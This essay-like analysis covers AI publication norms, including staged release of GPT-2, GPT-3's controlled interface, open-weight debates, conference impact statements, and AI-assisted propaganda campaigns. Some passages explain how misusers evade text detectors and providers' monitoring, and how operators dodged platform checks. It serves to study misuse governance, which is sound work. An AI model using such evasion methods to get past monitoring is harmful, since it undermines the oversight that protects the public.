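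Nuclear engineering is close to the opposite extreme from software. Shevlane and Dafoe consider what would have happened if scientists had published research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s. Publication would have made India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities but hardly better able to protect their own, because centrifuge designs don't help a country build shelters. Shevlane and Dafoe also note that nuclear weapons can deter attack, so spreading this knowledge to both sides would not necessarily lead to more war.

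They also warn that a field's slogans reflect its assumptions. Security researchers often say that publication lets users decide for themselves what to do about a flaw. This makes sense if users can install a patch, but it doesn't help much if they have no good way to protect themselves.

### Why AI misuse is harder to patch

AI often does things that previously only people could do, such as speaking, writing or playing poker. Attackers can therefore use it to take a person's place in social life, and there may be no faulty code to correct. In 2019, for example, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognize one another by voice, a habit that is useful and very hard to give up.

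A company can still protect itself fairly cheaply by requiring staff to call back on a known number before they send money. But each company has to adopt the rule separately, and employees have to follow it even when the caller sounds like an angry boss. So a social weakness can have a good patch and still leave many people exposed for a long time. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that some solution will exist in many cases. They claim only that AI misuse will be harder to patch on average than software vulnerabilities, and they support this with examples, not a count of cases. By the same reasoning, AI that attacks software should be easier to defend against than AI that imitates people.

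Some researchers proposed simply warning the public that machines could now write convincing text. People who took the warning seriously would have to check far more of what they read, and might stop believing true reports too.

Software might flag machine-made text or speech that people can't recognize, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that detection will be enough. Attackers can test their output against a detector and keep only what passes. The Grover team found that the articles left after this filtering were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Even a good detector may be impractical. For example, a telephone company might have to monitor private calls to catch fake voices, and it would sometimes flag real people. OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 also had trouble with false alarms.

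Defenders in AI also tend to need less help from publication. Facebook, for example, employs many AI researchers and would probably discover a new method before most criminals did. This argument is reasonable for big platforms, but it doesn't cover small newspapers, local forums or voters, who employ no researchers.

### GPT-2 as a test case

The factors give different answers for different parts of GPT-2 and different attackers. The table is an estimate based on what happened in 2019.

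| What OpenAI could share | Amateur | Spam business | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Little help without skill and money | Some help if it hires a specialist | Possibly the most useful part |
| Code | Little help without computing power | Much help if it can pay for training | Little help, since its programmers could write their own |
| Weights | Much help | Much help | Little help |

A typical amateur could have run GPT-2 but not trained it. The students who copied the model were exceptions, and they relied on free computing from Google.

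A spam business is probably in the Goldilocks zone for both the code and the weights, because it has programmers, equipment and a reason to produce a lot of text, but no research staff. The weights would have saved it the cost of training a copy and the wages of someone who knew how to train one.

Withholding the weights would hardly have slowed a state, which would have gained more from learning that a known method, applied at a larger scale, could write readable articles. The paper and the published samples had already shown this. OpenAI thus published what was probably most useful to a state and withheld what was most useful to weaker groups. This made sense if it aimed to slow the weaker groups, but was a poor plan if it was mainly worried about governments.

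The weights helped defenders less. Large platforms could train their own models. University researchers needed the weights for their work, but nobody could send the public a patch.

On these factors alone, delaying the release of GPT-2's weights looks right, and publishing the paper looks harmless or slightly risky. But the delay may have prevented almost nothing, because the model was so unreliable.

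### No weights and no numbers

The GPT-2 example shows the framework's biggest gap, which is that Shevlane and Dafoe list the factors to consider but don't say how much each should count. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) made a similar point about Swire's model, which ranks things only as high or low.

The missing numbers, which are the harm each successful attack does and how many attackers of each kind there are, can reverse the conclusion, so two careful people can agree about every factor and still disagree about whether to publish. Suppose a successful state campaign does 20 times as much harm as a criminal one. With the invented gains of 70 percentage points for a criminal business and 10 for a state, publication adds 0.7 units of expected harm from the business and 2 from the state. The state then matters more, although it is outside the Goldilocks zone. But if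 there are 50 such businesses for each state, together they add 35 units and matter far more.

Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that much more work is needed on measuring and weighing the factors. Even without numbers, their list is useful because it keeps people from considering only one side. Someone who says that defenders need to study a dangerous model has to explain which defenders, what they would do with it, and how their solution would reach anybody. Socher does not explain all of this when he argues for releasing CTRL.

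Researchers could also come to treat a list like this as a form to fill in to protect themselves, without thinking about what is new in their own case. This danger seems smaller in a field where most authors had not considered misuse at all, and the factors are too open-ended to tick off quickly.

### Should it matter that others will publish?

Researchers often say that withholding a result is pointless because another group will soon publish it, or because earlier papers already reveal most of it. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude this consideration from their framework. They tell researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

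The rule is justified because small effects add up. If ten papers each make a fraud 7 percent cheaper, together they cut its cost roughly in half (0.93^10 ≈ 0.48), even though each author can truthfully say that their own paper hardly mattered. The rule also explains why the framework counts what attackers would discover but not what other scientists would publish, since a shared norm can change only what the scientists do.

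The objection is that a researcher usually can't decide for the whole field. Suppose a careful team knows that a careless rival will release a similar model next month with no safeguards. The team may want every laboratory to wait, but it can't make the rival do so. If the team waits, it delays misuse by a month, and the rival's model arrives when nobody has a detector ready. Publishing first, with a detector, might leave people safer.

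The rule is also too broad in how it treats work that is already public. A new norm can't retract published papers, so attackers will have them whatever the field decides. In the later debate about open-weight models, people started from the opposite assumption and judged a release by the risk it adds to what is already available. A better version would count existing publications and ignore only those that colleagues could still be persuaded to delay. Even then, a team would need to judge how many colleagues would listen. In 2019 Leahy listened, but the Brown students never discussed their plans with OpenAI's policy team.

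For similar reasons, Shevlane and Dafoe advise judging a line of research rather than a single paper. Critics who thought GPT-2 was too hard to steer would have been more cautious under this approach, since Grover and CTRL soon overcame that weakness. The approach also requires more guesswork, because almost any general method in AI could eventually contribute to something harmful.

### AI-written propaganda in 2025 and 2026

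By 2026 language models could write far better text than GPT-2, and propagandists were using them. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that OpenAI banned. One group produced short comments and images that blamed data centers for rising electricity bills, and posted them from accounts posing as Americans. The other produced comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs. Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no visible response, and it found no sign that the campaigns had spread beyond their own accounts.

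The data center posts probably came from a social media team at a private company that worked for Chinese provincial governments. The team asked ChatGPT for comments, code to automate logins and help with their work reports. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's warning against thinking only about the most capable attackers. A state that employs brilliant scientists may still hire contractors for its propaganda, and those contractors have roughly the skills of a spam business. The state column in the table for GPT-2 is too simple, because some people working for a state are in the Goldilocks zone.

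The ten cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) include a comment-spamming operation apparently based in the Philippines. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), people who misuse the company's models usually combine them with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several AI models.

In these cases text was not enough, because the posts also had to reach an audience. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes how a Russian group found one. In October a new X account with few followers posted two fake videos about a Democratic Senate candidate. The videos were probably made with AI, and the group is known for using real actors with altered faces. A network of 15 suspected bots shared the post at once, and about 12 hours later three accounts with large followings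 shared one of the videos. One of the videos had about 857,000 views within a day. X then suspended the original account and one of the larger ones.

A researcher quoted by KPBS says that Russian groups increasingly pay influencers to spread their claims. Much of what propagandists need is therefore money and trusted accounts, which AI research doesn't provide. This weakens the case for withholding text generators in particular, because under the framework, knowledge is less dangerous when attackers also need many other resources.

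Defenders can also use evidence beyond the text itself. UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* reports on a study by Cyabra, a company that monitors social media. Cyabra looked at about 274,000 posts on six American election campaigns and judged that roughly one in nine showed signs of fake activity, based on clues such as many messages posted at the same moment, the age of the accounts and identical talking points. Some of the fake profiles were run by people, not programs. Real users still accounted for 99.8 percent of views on X, and there was no evidence that the networks had changed votes. Cyabra sells this kind of analysis, so it has a reason to find a lot of fake activity, which makes its low figure for fake views more believable.

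These clues partly resolve the doubts about detection, because a platform can remove a network of accounts without knowing who or what wrote the posts. But propagandists study these methods too. The Chinese contractors planned backup accounts and believable everyday personas to avoid Facebook's checks. Such clues are also little help in judging a single piece of content from a genuine account. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-generated advertisements worth over $137 million in the 2026 campaign. The project called this count "almost certainly" too low, because AI use is hard to detect.

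A text detector cannot catch someone who uses a chatbot to choose an audience and then writes every word himself. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that American officials worried that foreign governments would use ChatGPT and Claude, a similar system from Anthropic, to plan campaigns against the midterm elections, although it was unclear whether they were doing so.

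Detection also achieves little if defenders don't tell one another what they find. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners had weakened before the vote. In the framework, this problem falls under the cost of spreading a solution. Governments can change how they cooperate fairly quickly, unlike how people recognize a voice or trust a news story.

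These cases are weaker evidence about publication than about misuse. OpenAI's examples mostly involve people who used ChatGPT through the company's own service, so they don't show what attackers gained from published papers or weights. OpenAI also sees only its own customers, and it can count a campaign as a failure only after catching it. It couldn't tell why the Chinese operators had chosen an American model when the Chinese strategy it had studied earlier relied on Chinese open-weight models running on local machines. Campaigns that use local open-weight models would be a much better test of whether releasing weights helps attackers, but the developer of such a model has no accounts to watch or ban.

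## GPT-3 and access without release

OpenAI can ban propagandists from ChatGPT because the model runs on the company's own computers and customers only send it requests. The company first sold access to a language model this way in June 2020, when it launched an interface to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. It had published a paper describing GPT-3 but kept the weights private.

The largest GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2, and people could give it a new task by describing it. In an example from the paper, the user asks for a translation from English to French, shows that "sea otter" becomes "loutre de mer", and then writes "cheese". The model should continue with "fromage". GPT-3 could also answer trivia questions, correct grammar and write fake news articles that readers generally couldn't tell from real ones. Shevlane points out that being able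 to give tasks this way made an interface more practical, because people who can get a model to do a job by typing a request have less need for a copy to retrain.

### From research tool to product

OpenAI's researchers built the interface around January 2020 for their colleagues, because they learned more about the model when more people tried it. They soon saw that they could sell it. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and Cameron, the senior employee who had explained the GPT-2 decision to Shevlane, said that showing the company could make money helped its relationship with Microsoft. OpenAI announced in September 2020 that it had also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products.

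Some OpenAI staff wanted GPT-3 to attract little notice because they feared speeding up the development of AI as capable as people. They held the paper back for months and then published what Cameron called "a really big, dull paper", which discussed the model's weaknesses at length. The product drew attention anyway, since a company can hardly sell a model while playing down what it can do. In July, early users showed online that GPT-3 could write working computer code, and searches for its name rose sharply around the world.

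OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering GPT-3 through an interface instead of releasing the model. Sales would pay for its research, including research on safety. Small companies couldn't afford to run such a large model themselves, so a hosted service would reach more of them. And OpenAI could restrict access if a use turned out to be harmful.

This control depends on nobody else openly releasing a similar model. Other teams had matched GPT-2 within months, but when Shevlane finished his chapter in February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, nobody had released an open model of that size. He calls the barrier a compute moat. Training GPT-3 cost something like $10 million and took a team of engineers to spread the work across many machines. Several developers kept similar models private, and two companies, Cohere and AI21, sold access under rules much like OpenAI's. AI21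 seems to have modeled its rules closely on OpenAI's, because in its terms of use its own name often linked to OpenAI's charter.

### What an interface lets the provider do

In 2021, a company that wanted to sell a GPT-3 chatbot for children's mathematics questions had to submit it to OpenAI before launch. OpenAI's reviewers asked who would use it, how open-ended it was and how the company would handle misuse. A chatbot limited to mathematics would probably have passed, but one that wrote anything its users liked would probably have failed, because it would have given strangers unrestricted use of the model without OpenAI's checks.

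The company could keep its chatbot on mathematics by adding the same text before every question. This text might contain two mathematics questions with correct answers, then a question about an American election with the reply that the chatbot only discusses mathematics. GPT-3 would usually continue the pattern. OpenAI could check automatically that every request included the text, and its staff sometimes logged in to a customer's product and tried to make it misbehave.

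After launch, OpenAI monitored GPT-3's inputs and outputs. By March 2021 the model was generating about 4.5 billion words a day. Checking all of them would have taken 37,500 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. OpenAI used programs instead, including one that recognized political text and could help it detect election propaganda.

When the monitoring found a problem, OpenAI could close the account, ask the customer to change the product, or rewrite its rules for everyone. In April 2021 it emerged that players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, were using it to write sexual stories about children. OpenAI had detected this and asked the game's makers to add a filter. Players then complained about their privacy and about false alarms, such as the filter flagging a reference to an "8-year-old laptop".

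People who use a model through an interface can't copy it, strip out its safeguards or keep using it after the provider cuts them off. They could try to train an imitation on its answers, so OpenAI limited how much each customer could use GPT-3. It also showed only the five most likely next words unless a customer asked for more. An OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Robin thought only one of the largest customers could have gathered enough text to imitate GPT-3.

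These controls are much weaker when misuse looks like ordinary use. A provider cannot tell from a harmless self-help article that its readers will believe a person wrote it. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, had no access to GPT-3, so he asked a doctoral student to run his requests. For two weeks he posted roughly one GPT-3 article a day as if a person had written it. One of them, on feeling unproductive, reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. OpenAI did not intervene, and Porr stopped because he had made his point.

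Monitoring has had clearer successes against other kinds of misuse. OpenAI (2024) reported that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt hackers working for several governments, who were using its later models to help with cyberattacks. This is the company's own account of its success, but if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, where OpenAI could not have seen what they were doing.

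### Structured access

In *Structured Access* (2022), Shevlane turns these practices into a general proposal that developers should let people use an AI system through a controlled interaction, which limits harmful uses and stops users from removing the limits. He compares this to a laboratory that prints DNA to order, supplying customers with the DNA they need for research while screening their orders for anything that could help make a weapon.

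The proposal needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Some are part of the software, such as a filter, and others are procedures, such as checking applicants. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining the system to get around the use controls, or from building their own version without them.

Every publishing option that Shevlane and Dafoe compared in their 2020 framework was a choice about how much information to share and with whom. Shevlane now argued that such choices could never separate good uses of a model from bad ones, because a user who knows enough to run a model for good purposes also knows enough to run it for bad ones.

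Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would give offensive replies, so they released the model without the code that produces text. Users either got no text at all or found substitute code online and got the model's full output, including any offensive replies. Shevlane doesn't count GPT-2's staged release as structured access either, because the smaller versions were worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones.

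A developer can let people use a model without releasing its weights, which anyone who has them can copy. A spam business in the framework's Goldilocks zone then gets only a service that the provider can monitor and withdraw. Defenders can use the same service for their research. The provider also doesn't have to predict every misuse in advance, because it can correct mistakes later.

Developers can build some protection into models that people run themselves, for instance by training a model to work only with a secret key, or to fail if someone alters its weights. Shevlane calls this an uphill struggle but thinks it is worth pursuing for products such as self-driving cars, which can't always rely on an internet connection.

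Structured access does much less to limit the spread of ideas. The GPT-3 paper and OpenAI's related studies showed that scaling up a model, with more data and computing, reliably improves it. Several Chinese groups then built similar models. Connor Leahy told Shevlane that 99.9 percent of GPT-3's damage happened when OpenAI published the paper. His figure is rhetorical, but if the main danger is a faster AI race, controlling access to one model does little to reduce it.

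### Power, honesty and commercial secrets

One objection to offering a model only through an interface is that the company decides what everyone else may do with an important technology. Shevlane replies that releasing the weights doesn't give the public that power either, because each person who downloads a model can use it but has no say over how others do. He also doubts that weaker people would benefit most from free access, since an employee couldn't use a freely available AI surveillance system to monitor the boss.

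He thinks that interfaces could make AI easier for democracies to govern. A state can order one provider to refuse certain uses, much as it forbids shops to sell alcohol to children, but it would have to track down thousands of people running their own copies. This is a good argument for an interface with public rules. In 2022 there were few such rules, and he concedes that democratic control of interfaces did not yet exist. Cameron told him that small companies shouldn't be making these decisions but had to while governments weren't. An authoritarian government could also give orders to a provider, and users without the weights would have no other way to use the model.

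Users also have to trust what the provider tells them. A language researcher pointed out to Shevlane that without GPT-3's training data, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether an impressive answer was new or copied from a web page. OpenAI said it was constantly upgrading the technology behind the interface, so a researcher who repeated an experiment a year later could be testing a different model.

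Companies can also call a secret a safety measure when it mainly protects their business. OpenAI was open about wanting revenue, and Shevlane suggests that protection against misuse may have been a bonus of its business strategy. One test is whether a particular secret would hinder someone trying to misuse the model. Keeping the weights secret clearly does. Shevlane couldn't tell whether OpenAI withheld the training data for legal reasons or to slow down imitators. He also wanted it to publish figures on what customers used GPT-3 for, which would have helped outsiders study its effects on society. Such figures would probably not help a spammer. Some companies have since kept more of their methods secret, which raises the same question of whether the secrecy hinders misuse.

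### EleutherAI's case for release

EleutherAI began in July 2020, when Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started an online chat group for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 openly. Leahy had withheld his copy of GPT-2 a year earlier, but he now thought researchers needed open models of this kind.

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argued that withholding these models was futile. Several rich organizations already had them, and it guessed that the most dangerous 1 percent of people would do more than 99 percent of the damage. Those people would get the models anyway, so it was better to let everyone else study them. The state hackers whom OpenAI later caught are evidence against the claim that withholding was futile. They were presumably among the most capable attackers, yet they used a company's interface, where the company could see them and shut them out.

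EleutherAI's argument about research is stronger. In a statement for the group on a US senator's website, Stella Biderman said its founders felt that keeping GPT-3 closed stifled research on the model's abilities, limitations and biases. Leahy told VentureBeat that he wanted academics to study such models "instead of having everything locked inside industry labs". He also told Shevlane that nobody yet knew how to make very advanced AI do what people want, and he thought that until somebody did, it hardly mattered whether good or bad people had it. This makes sense if the control problem is the main danger, but it does little to address near-term misuse such as fraud.

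Google could not lend EleutherAI enough computing power, and by December 2020 the group was ready to give up. Then CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin mining company, offered its machines in return for help choosing and testing hardware. A global chip shortage slowed the group further. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, which was about a ninth the size of GPT-3. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) acknowledges that the release might speed up work on stronger AI, but judges that the benefit to ethics and safety researchers outweighs that risk.

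*Publication decisions for large language models* estimates that EleutherAI would have finished about two months sooner if GPT-3's training code had been public, with a likely range of one to six months. It estimates that Meta, which later released OPT-175B, a model of GPT-3's size, would have saved only two weeks. These are one author's judgments, but they suggest that lacking the code was a minor obstacle for a rich company with experienced engineers.

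Open weights also give people less access than the term suggests. Leahy said that people constantly complained they couldn't run even a 2.7-billion-parameter model, and that running GPT-3 would take hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. He agreed with Shevlane that offering a model through an interface is in some ways more open than releasing its weights.

### What outside researchers can study

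OpenAI offered free access to academics, and by September 2020 it had tens of thousands of applicants but had admitted very few. A few months after the launch, Cameron counted more than 15 universities with access, compared with four research partners for GPT-2. In November 2021 OpenAI stopped requiring approval for personal and research use, but only in countries on its list, which excluded China and Russia.

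Outsiders learned a lot about GPT-3 through the interface, although many experiments were impossible. They found that it reproduced prejudice against Muslims, and they tested how truthfully it answered questions. Cameron admitted that users had got it to write much better code than OpenAI's own staff had.

| Research task | GPT-3's interface (early 2022) | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test abilities and biases | Yes, within a usage limit | Yes, with enough hardware |
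| Train the model further on new examples | Yes, on OpenAI's servers | Yes |
| See which parts of the model respond to a text | No | Yes |
| Change particular weights and observe the effect | No | Yes |
| Search the training data | No | Only if the developer shares it |
| Compare versions saved during training | No | Only if the developer shares them |

Robin argued that this mattered less than it seemed, because researchers who study a model's inner workings could still learn plenty from small ones. This was true for basic questions, but people were excited about GPT-3 because it could do things that smaller models couldn't, and those abilities are hard to study in a small model.

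Shevlane suggested ways to narrow the gap. A researcher could send the developer a program that analyzes the model's inner workings, and the developer could run it and return the results. Approved researchers could have deeper access if they promised not to share anything that would help someone copy the model. An independent organization could host models from many developers and apply the same rules to all of them. This would help university laboratories that can't afford to run an interface, and companies would make fewer of the decisions themselves. Developers could offer similar tiers of access to other groups, such as security experts who need a model with strong hacking skills.

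OpenAI widened access to GPT-3. From December 2021, for instance, it let users train the model on their own examples. Common rules for access developed more slowly. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) still called on universities and companies to develop standard procedures for granting access, and suggested that the National AI Research Resource, an American program, could set them. It also warned that such programs might favor institutions that were already well off.

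By then OpenAI itself counted academic research on model internals among the benefits of open weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also said that open weights help safety research and make flaws easier to find, but that a developer can't ensure every downloaded copy receives a safety update.

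## Rules for publishing AI papers

OpenAI's interface gave it some control over GPT-3, but anyone could read the GPT-3 paper. The paper appeared in 2020 at NeurIPS, the largest of the prestigious AI conferences, which that year began requiring authors to discuss what harm their work might do. Anyone who wants rules for papers has to work through institutions like NeurIPS, because nearly every important paper passes through them.

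### The 2020 impact statements

The organizers were responding to complaints about the previous conference. One 2019 paper described a program that drew a person's face from a recording of their voice, and another described a program that guessed from a news photograph whether its publisher leaned left or right. According to Shevlane, critics on Twitter objected mainly to the assumptions behind this work. An organizer he calls Taylor told him that the outgoing committee had passed the problem on as one that had to be addressed.

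In 2018, Brent Hecht and colleagues had complained that computing researchers wrote about the benefits of their work and left out the risks, and had suggested using peer review to change this. Taylor's committee took up the idea. Shevlane, Dafoe and five others then wrote an unofficial guide to help authors with their statements, and NeurIPS linked to it. The Oxford researchers therefore had some documented influence on how authors were told to meet the requirement, though they didn't invent it. Shevlane, who had helped people use the system, later judged it harshly.

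Every paper needed a section on its possible good and bad consequences for society, which did not count toward the eight-page limit. Very theoretical papers could state that the question did not apply. The organizers said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but the call for papers warned that they might reject one on ethical grounds. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, thought these two messages could confuse people.

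Reviewers could also flag papers as ethically worrying, and advisers with some expertise in ethics then read those that were otherwise likely to be accepted. Thirteen of the more than 9,400 submissions reached this stage. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors rewrote the statement or removed a problematic dataset.

These figures come from the Oxford group's own analysis, *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021), which compared the requirement with older checks on research.

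| Who checks | Which research | What effects | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Nearly all papers | Later effects on society, good and bad | After the work is finished |
| University ethics boards | Studies of people | Direct effects on those people | Before the work begins |
| Research funders | All applications | Later effects on society, mainly good | Before the work begins |

A conference reviews work too late to change what the researchers did, and it requires a harder prediction from them than an ethics board does. Some evidence suggested that scientists would struggle with such predictions. A British funder once asked nanoscience applicants to list any environmental, health or social risks their projects might pose. Very few mentioned the environment, none mentioned future effects on society, and most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. Some said afterward that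 they had felt they lacked the expertise. The applicants who did better had brought in specialists from other fields.

### What the authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 statements from the 2020 conference. The average statement was 169 words long, and the shortest was "Not applicable". About 10 percent of authors effectively declined to write one, rising to 25 percent among theory authors. The GPT-3 paper had the longest statement, at 4,337 words, which discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis.

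Ashurst and colleagues counted words to see whether authors emphasized benefits over harms. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times in the average statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. The researchers call this measure crude, since an author who mentions a use in hospitals probably means it as a benefit even without using a positive word. Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 statements closely and found the same tendency. Some authors listed only benefits, and others wrote mostly about benefits and ended with a short warning.

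| Subject | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| The environment | 10% |
| Jobs and work | 6% |
| Media, including fake news | 6% |

Only a few statements mentioned fake news, the danger that had led OpenAI to delay GPT-2, and at least one of those was about detecting it. This is partly because most of the papers had nothing to do with generating text or images. It is more worrying that some statements argued a method was unlikely to aid misuse because it only improved on existing ones, an argument Shevlane and Dafoe had asked researchers to set aside.

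*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed about 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to the conference. The vast majority had spent less than two hours on their broader impact statement, and just under half had spent less than one. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one of them wrote. Others valued having to think about the question, and 16 percent had asked somebody outside for help. The survey is small, but its results are consistent with how short the statements were.

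An academic whom Shevlane calls Khal told him that authors choose safe subjects for the statement because they want the paper accepted, and a reviewer who dislikes an opinion in the statement might mark it down. Khal's colleagues worked on general training methods, and many of them wrote that a better method might reduce carbon emissions because they thought they were expected to say something like that. Company researchers also had to satisfy lawyers and press officers, since a journalist could easily turn a frank admission into a headline. Nearly two in five of the papers had at least one author from a company.

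### What replaced them

The requirement lasted one year. The next year's organizers reported that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) described the replacement, a list of questions for authors about such things as their code, the limits of their results and possible harm to society. Answering "no" was acceptable in some cases, and the organizers told reviewers to reward candor about harm. Authors could discuss harm anywhere in the paper, but the discussion now counted toward the page limit, which rose from eight pages to nine, so they could use the extra page for another experiment instead.

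The conference expanded ethics review at the same time. It recruited 105 ethics reviewers, who read every flagged paper whether or not it was likely to be accepted. They judged nine papers to be the most serious cases. The conference accepted eight of these after their authors made changes and rejected the other.

Shevlane read the reviews of 14 papers, mostly to see what the reviewers asked for. One paper described how to identify people by how they play chess, and implied that the method would work on other behavior, such as writing. The organizers asked for more discussion of the dangers. The authors added a section arguing that such methods should first be studied in a harmless setting like chess, and the paper was accepted with its method intact.

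Another paper presented a method for steering the text that models like GPT-2 produce. Better steering would also help propagandists, but the ethics reviewers objected mainly to how cheerfully the paper described its benefits. One reviewer called the problem of reducing the risks "extremely complex" and suggested that the authors say so. The authors copied the phrase into the paper, which the conference accepted.

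Shevlane concludes that the system governs how researchers write about risk but does little to limit the risk itself. The organizers would partly agree, since they described the 2021 reviews as educational and said they did not want to police submissions. Such education might change which projects researchers choose years later, but Shevlane did not try to measure this.

### Why a conference can't hold back dangerous research

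Conferences review papers one at a time, but the danger usually comes from many papers together. A 1986 paper popularized backpropagation, the procedure used to adjust a model's weights during training. Nearly every modern AI system depends on it, but no reviewer at the time could have foreseen all the consequences. Most NeurIPS papers make small additions to general methods like this one.

Reviewing papers one at a time can even remove the largest risks from the discussion. In 2021, a paper submitted to ICLR, another major conference, stated that the work was relevant to building human-level AI, which might escape human control. A reviewer said the statement lacked nuance and asked the researchers to address the specific implications of their paper. They replaced it with a sentence saying that they could foresee no negative social impact. The reviewer's request was reasonable, because one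 paper on training simulated robots hardly changes the chance that AI will escape human control. But the revised paper told readers less about what the researchers feared.

Rejection is also too drastic for regular use. If the worst danger is that AI becomes more powerful before anyone can control it, the most dangerous papers will often be the best ones. An AI safety researcher whom Shevlane interviewed roughly agreed. The obvious example is the GPT-3 paper, which OpenAI had hesitated to publish and which won a Best Paper award at NeurIPS. A conference that refused its strongest papers would soon lose authors to other conferences.

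Rejecting a paper rarely keeps it secret, since authors often post their work online before the review is finished. In 1939 Leo Szilard and his colleagues had a better plan for papers on nuclear fission. Researchers would send them to the journal *Physical Review*, which would record the date each one arrived but delay publication, so that the authors would still get credit for being first. The plan failed when a French team published the key result elsewhere. NeurIPS has no such arrangement, although it would remove one of the main reasons researchers hurry to publish.

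In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to complete the checklist but not to include a section on broader impacts. Its code of ethics bars research whose main aim is to make weapons more lethal. Under the code, developers should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct. Salesforce published a similar code of conduct with CTRL. The NeurIPS code also asks authors to give outsiders what they need to examine and reproduce their work, which can include the weights, but it has no guidance for cases where this conflicts with the safeguards.

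Ethics reviewers still only advise. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) says that the main reviewers and organizers alone decide which papers to accept, and that they rarely reject papers for gross violations of the code. The practice has spread widely to other conferences, though in a weak form. By 2022 CVPR, a large conference on computer vision, was asking reviewers to give authors credit for serious discussion of ethics, and the main language-processing conferences had ethics reviews.

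### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

After its 2019 dinner with OpenAI, the Partnership on AI developed advice for the whole field. In May 2021 it published *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, a white paper with six recommendations, two for each of three groups. It advised researchers to say more in their papers about possible consequences and to make talking about them normal. It advised research managers to look for harmful consequences earlier in a project and to praise staff who find them. It advised conferences and journals to make consequences part of peer review and to set up a separate process for papers that raise particular risks.

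The Partnership distinguished research ethics, meaning how scientists treat the people and data they study, from the later effects of research. Shevlane found that NeurIPS reviewers kept drifting toward research ethics because it is easier to check. When one paper used brain scans from monkeys to improve an AI vision system, the ethics reviewers asked how the monkeys had been treated. The white paper also listed work that shifts a field's basic assumptions as something that may deserve more caution, which is close to the view that the best papers can be the riskiest.

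Conferences now do much of what the Partnership asked of them, but this doesn't show that NeurIPS followed its advice. NeurIPS introduced its statements and ethics review in 2020 and announced its checklist in March 2021, before the white paper came out. The Partnership and the conference organizers drew on the same debate, and the Partnership may well have learned from NeurIPS.

The advice to managers could matter more, because a laboratory can still change a project while it is under way. It is also the hardest to check, since companies rarely publish their internal reviews. The six recommendations are not binding, and a laboratory that ignored them all could still publish at NeurIPS if it completed the checklist.

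### The 2025 protein-design disclosure

In October 2025 the journal *Science* published a study after a process much closer to coordinated disclosure. It concerned companies that make DNA to order. Many of them use software to check whether an order could help someone make a dangerous protein, such as a toxin. Researchers at Microsoft discovered in late 2023 that AI tools for designing proteins had created a weakness in this software.

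*Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) describes the response. Before publishing, Microsoft alerted the American government and the makers of the screening software. The researchers then spent most of a year working confidentially with those makers and with DNA companies on a patch. On average, the patched software caught about 97 percent of the AI-designed sequences that were most likely to be dangerous. The team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

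Anyone can read the paper, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, controls access to the data and code that would help someone exploit the weakness. Applicants have to say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and biosecurity experts review the requests. IBBIS sorts the material into levels by how dangerous it is. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to keep the system running, which matters because honest researchers would also lose access if no one answered requests.

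This is a much stricter check than the Grover team's. It also keeps the company that found the problem from deciding alone who may study it, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

The factors in the 2020 framework strongly favor telling defenders first and publishing later in this case. There were only a few software makers and DNA companies to contact, and they could install an update without asking the public to change its behavior. They gained a lot from the warning because they had not noticed the problem. Attackers could already get the design tools, so somebody else might have found the weakness even if the researchers had kept quiet. An attacker who read the paper would still need a laboratory and considerable skill.

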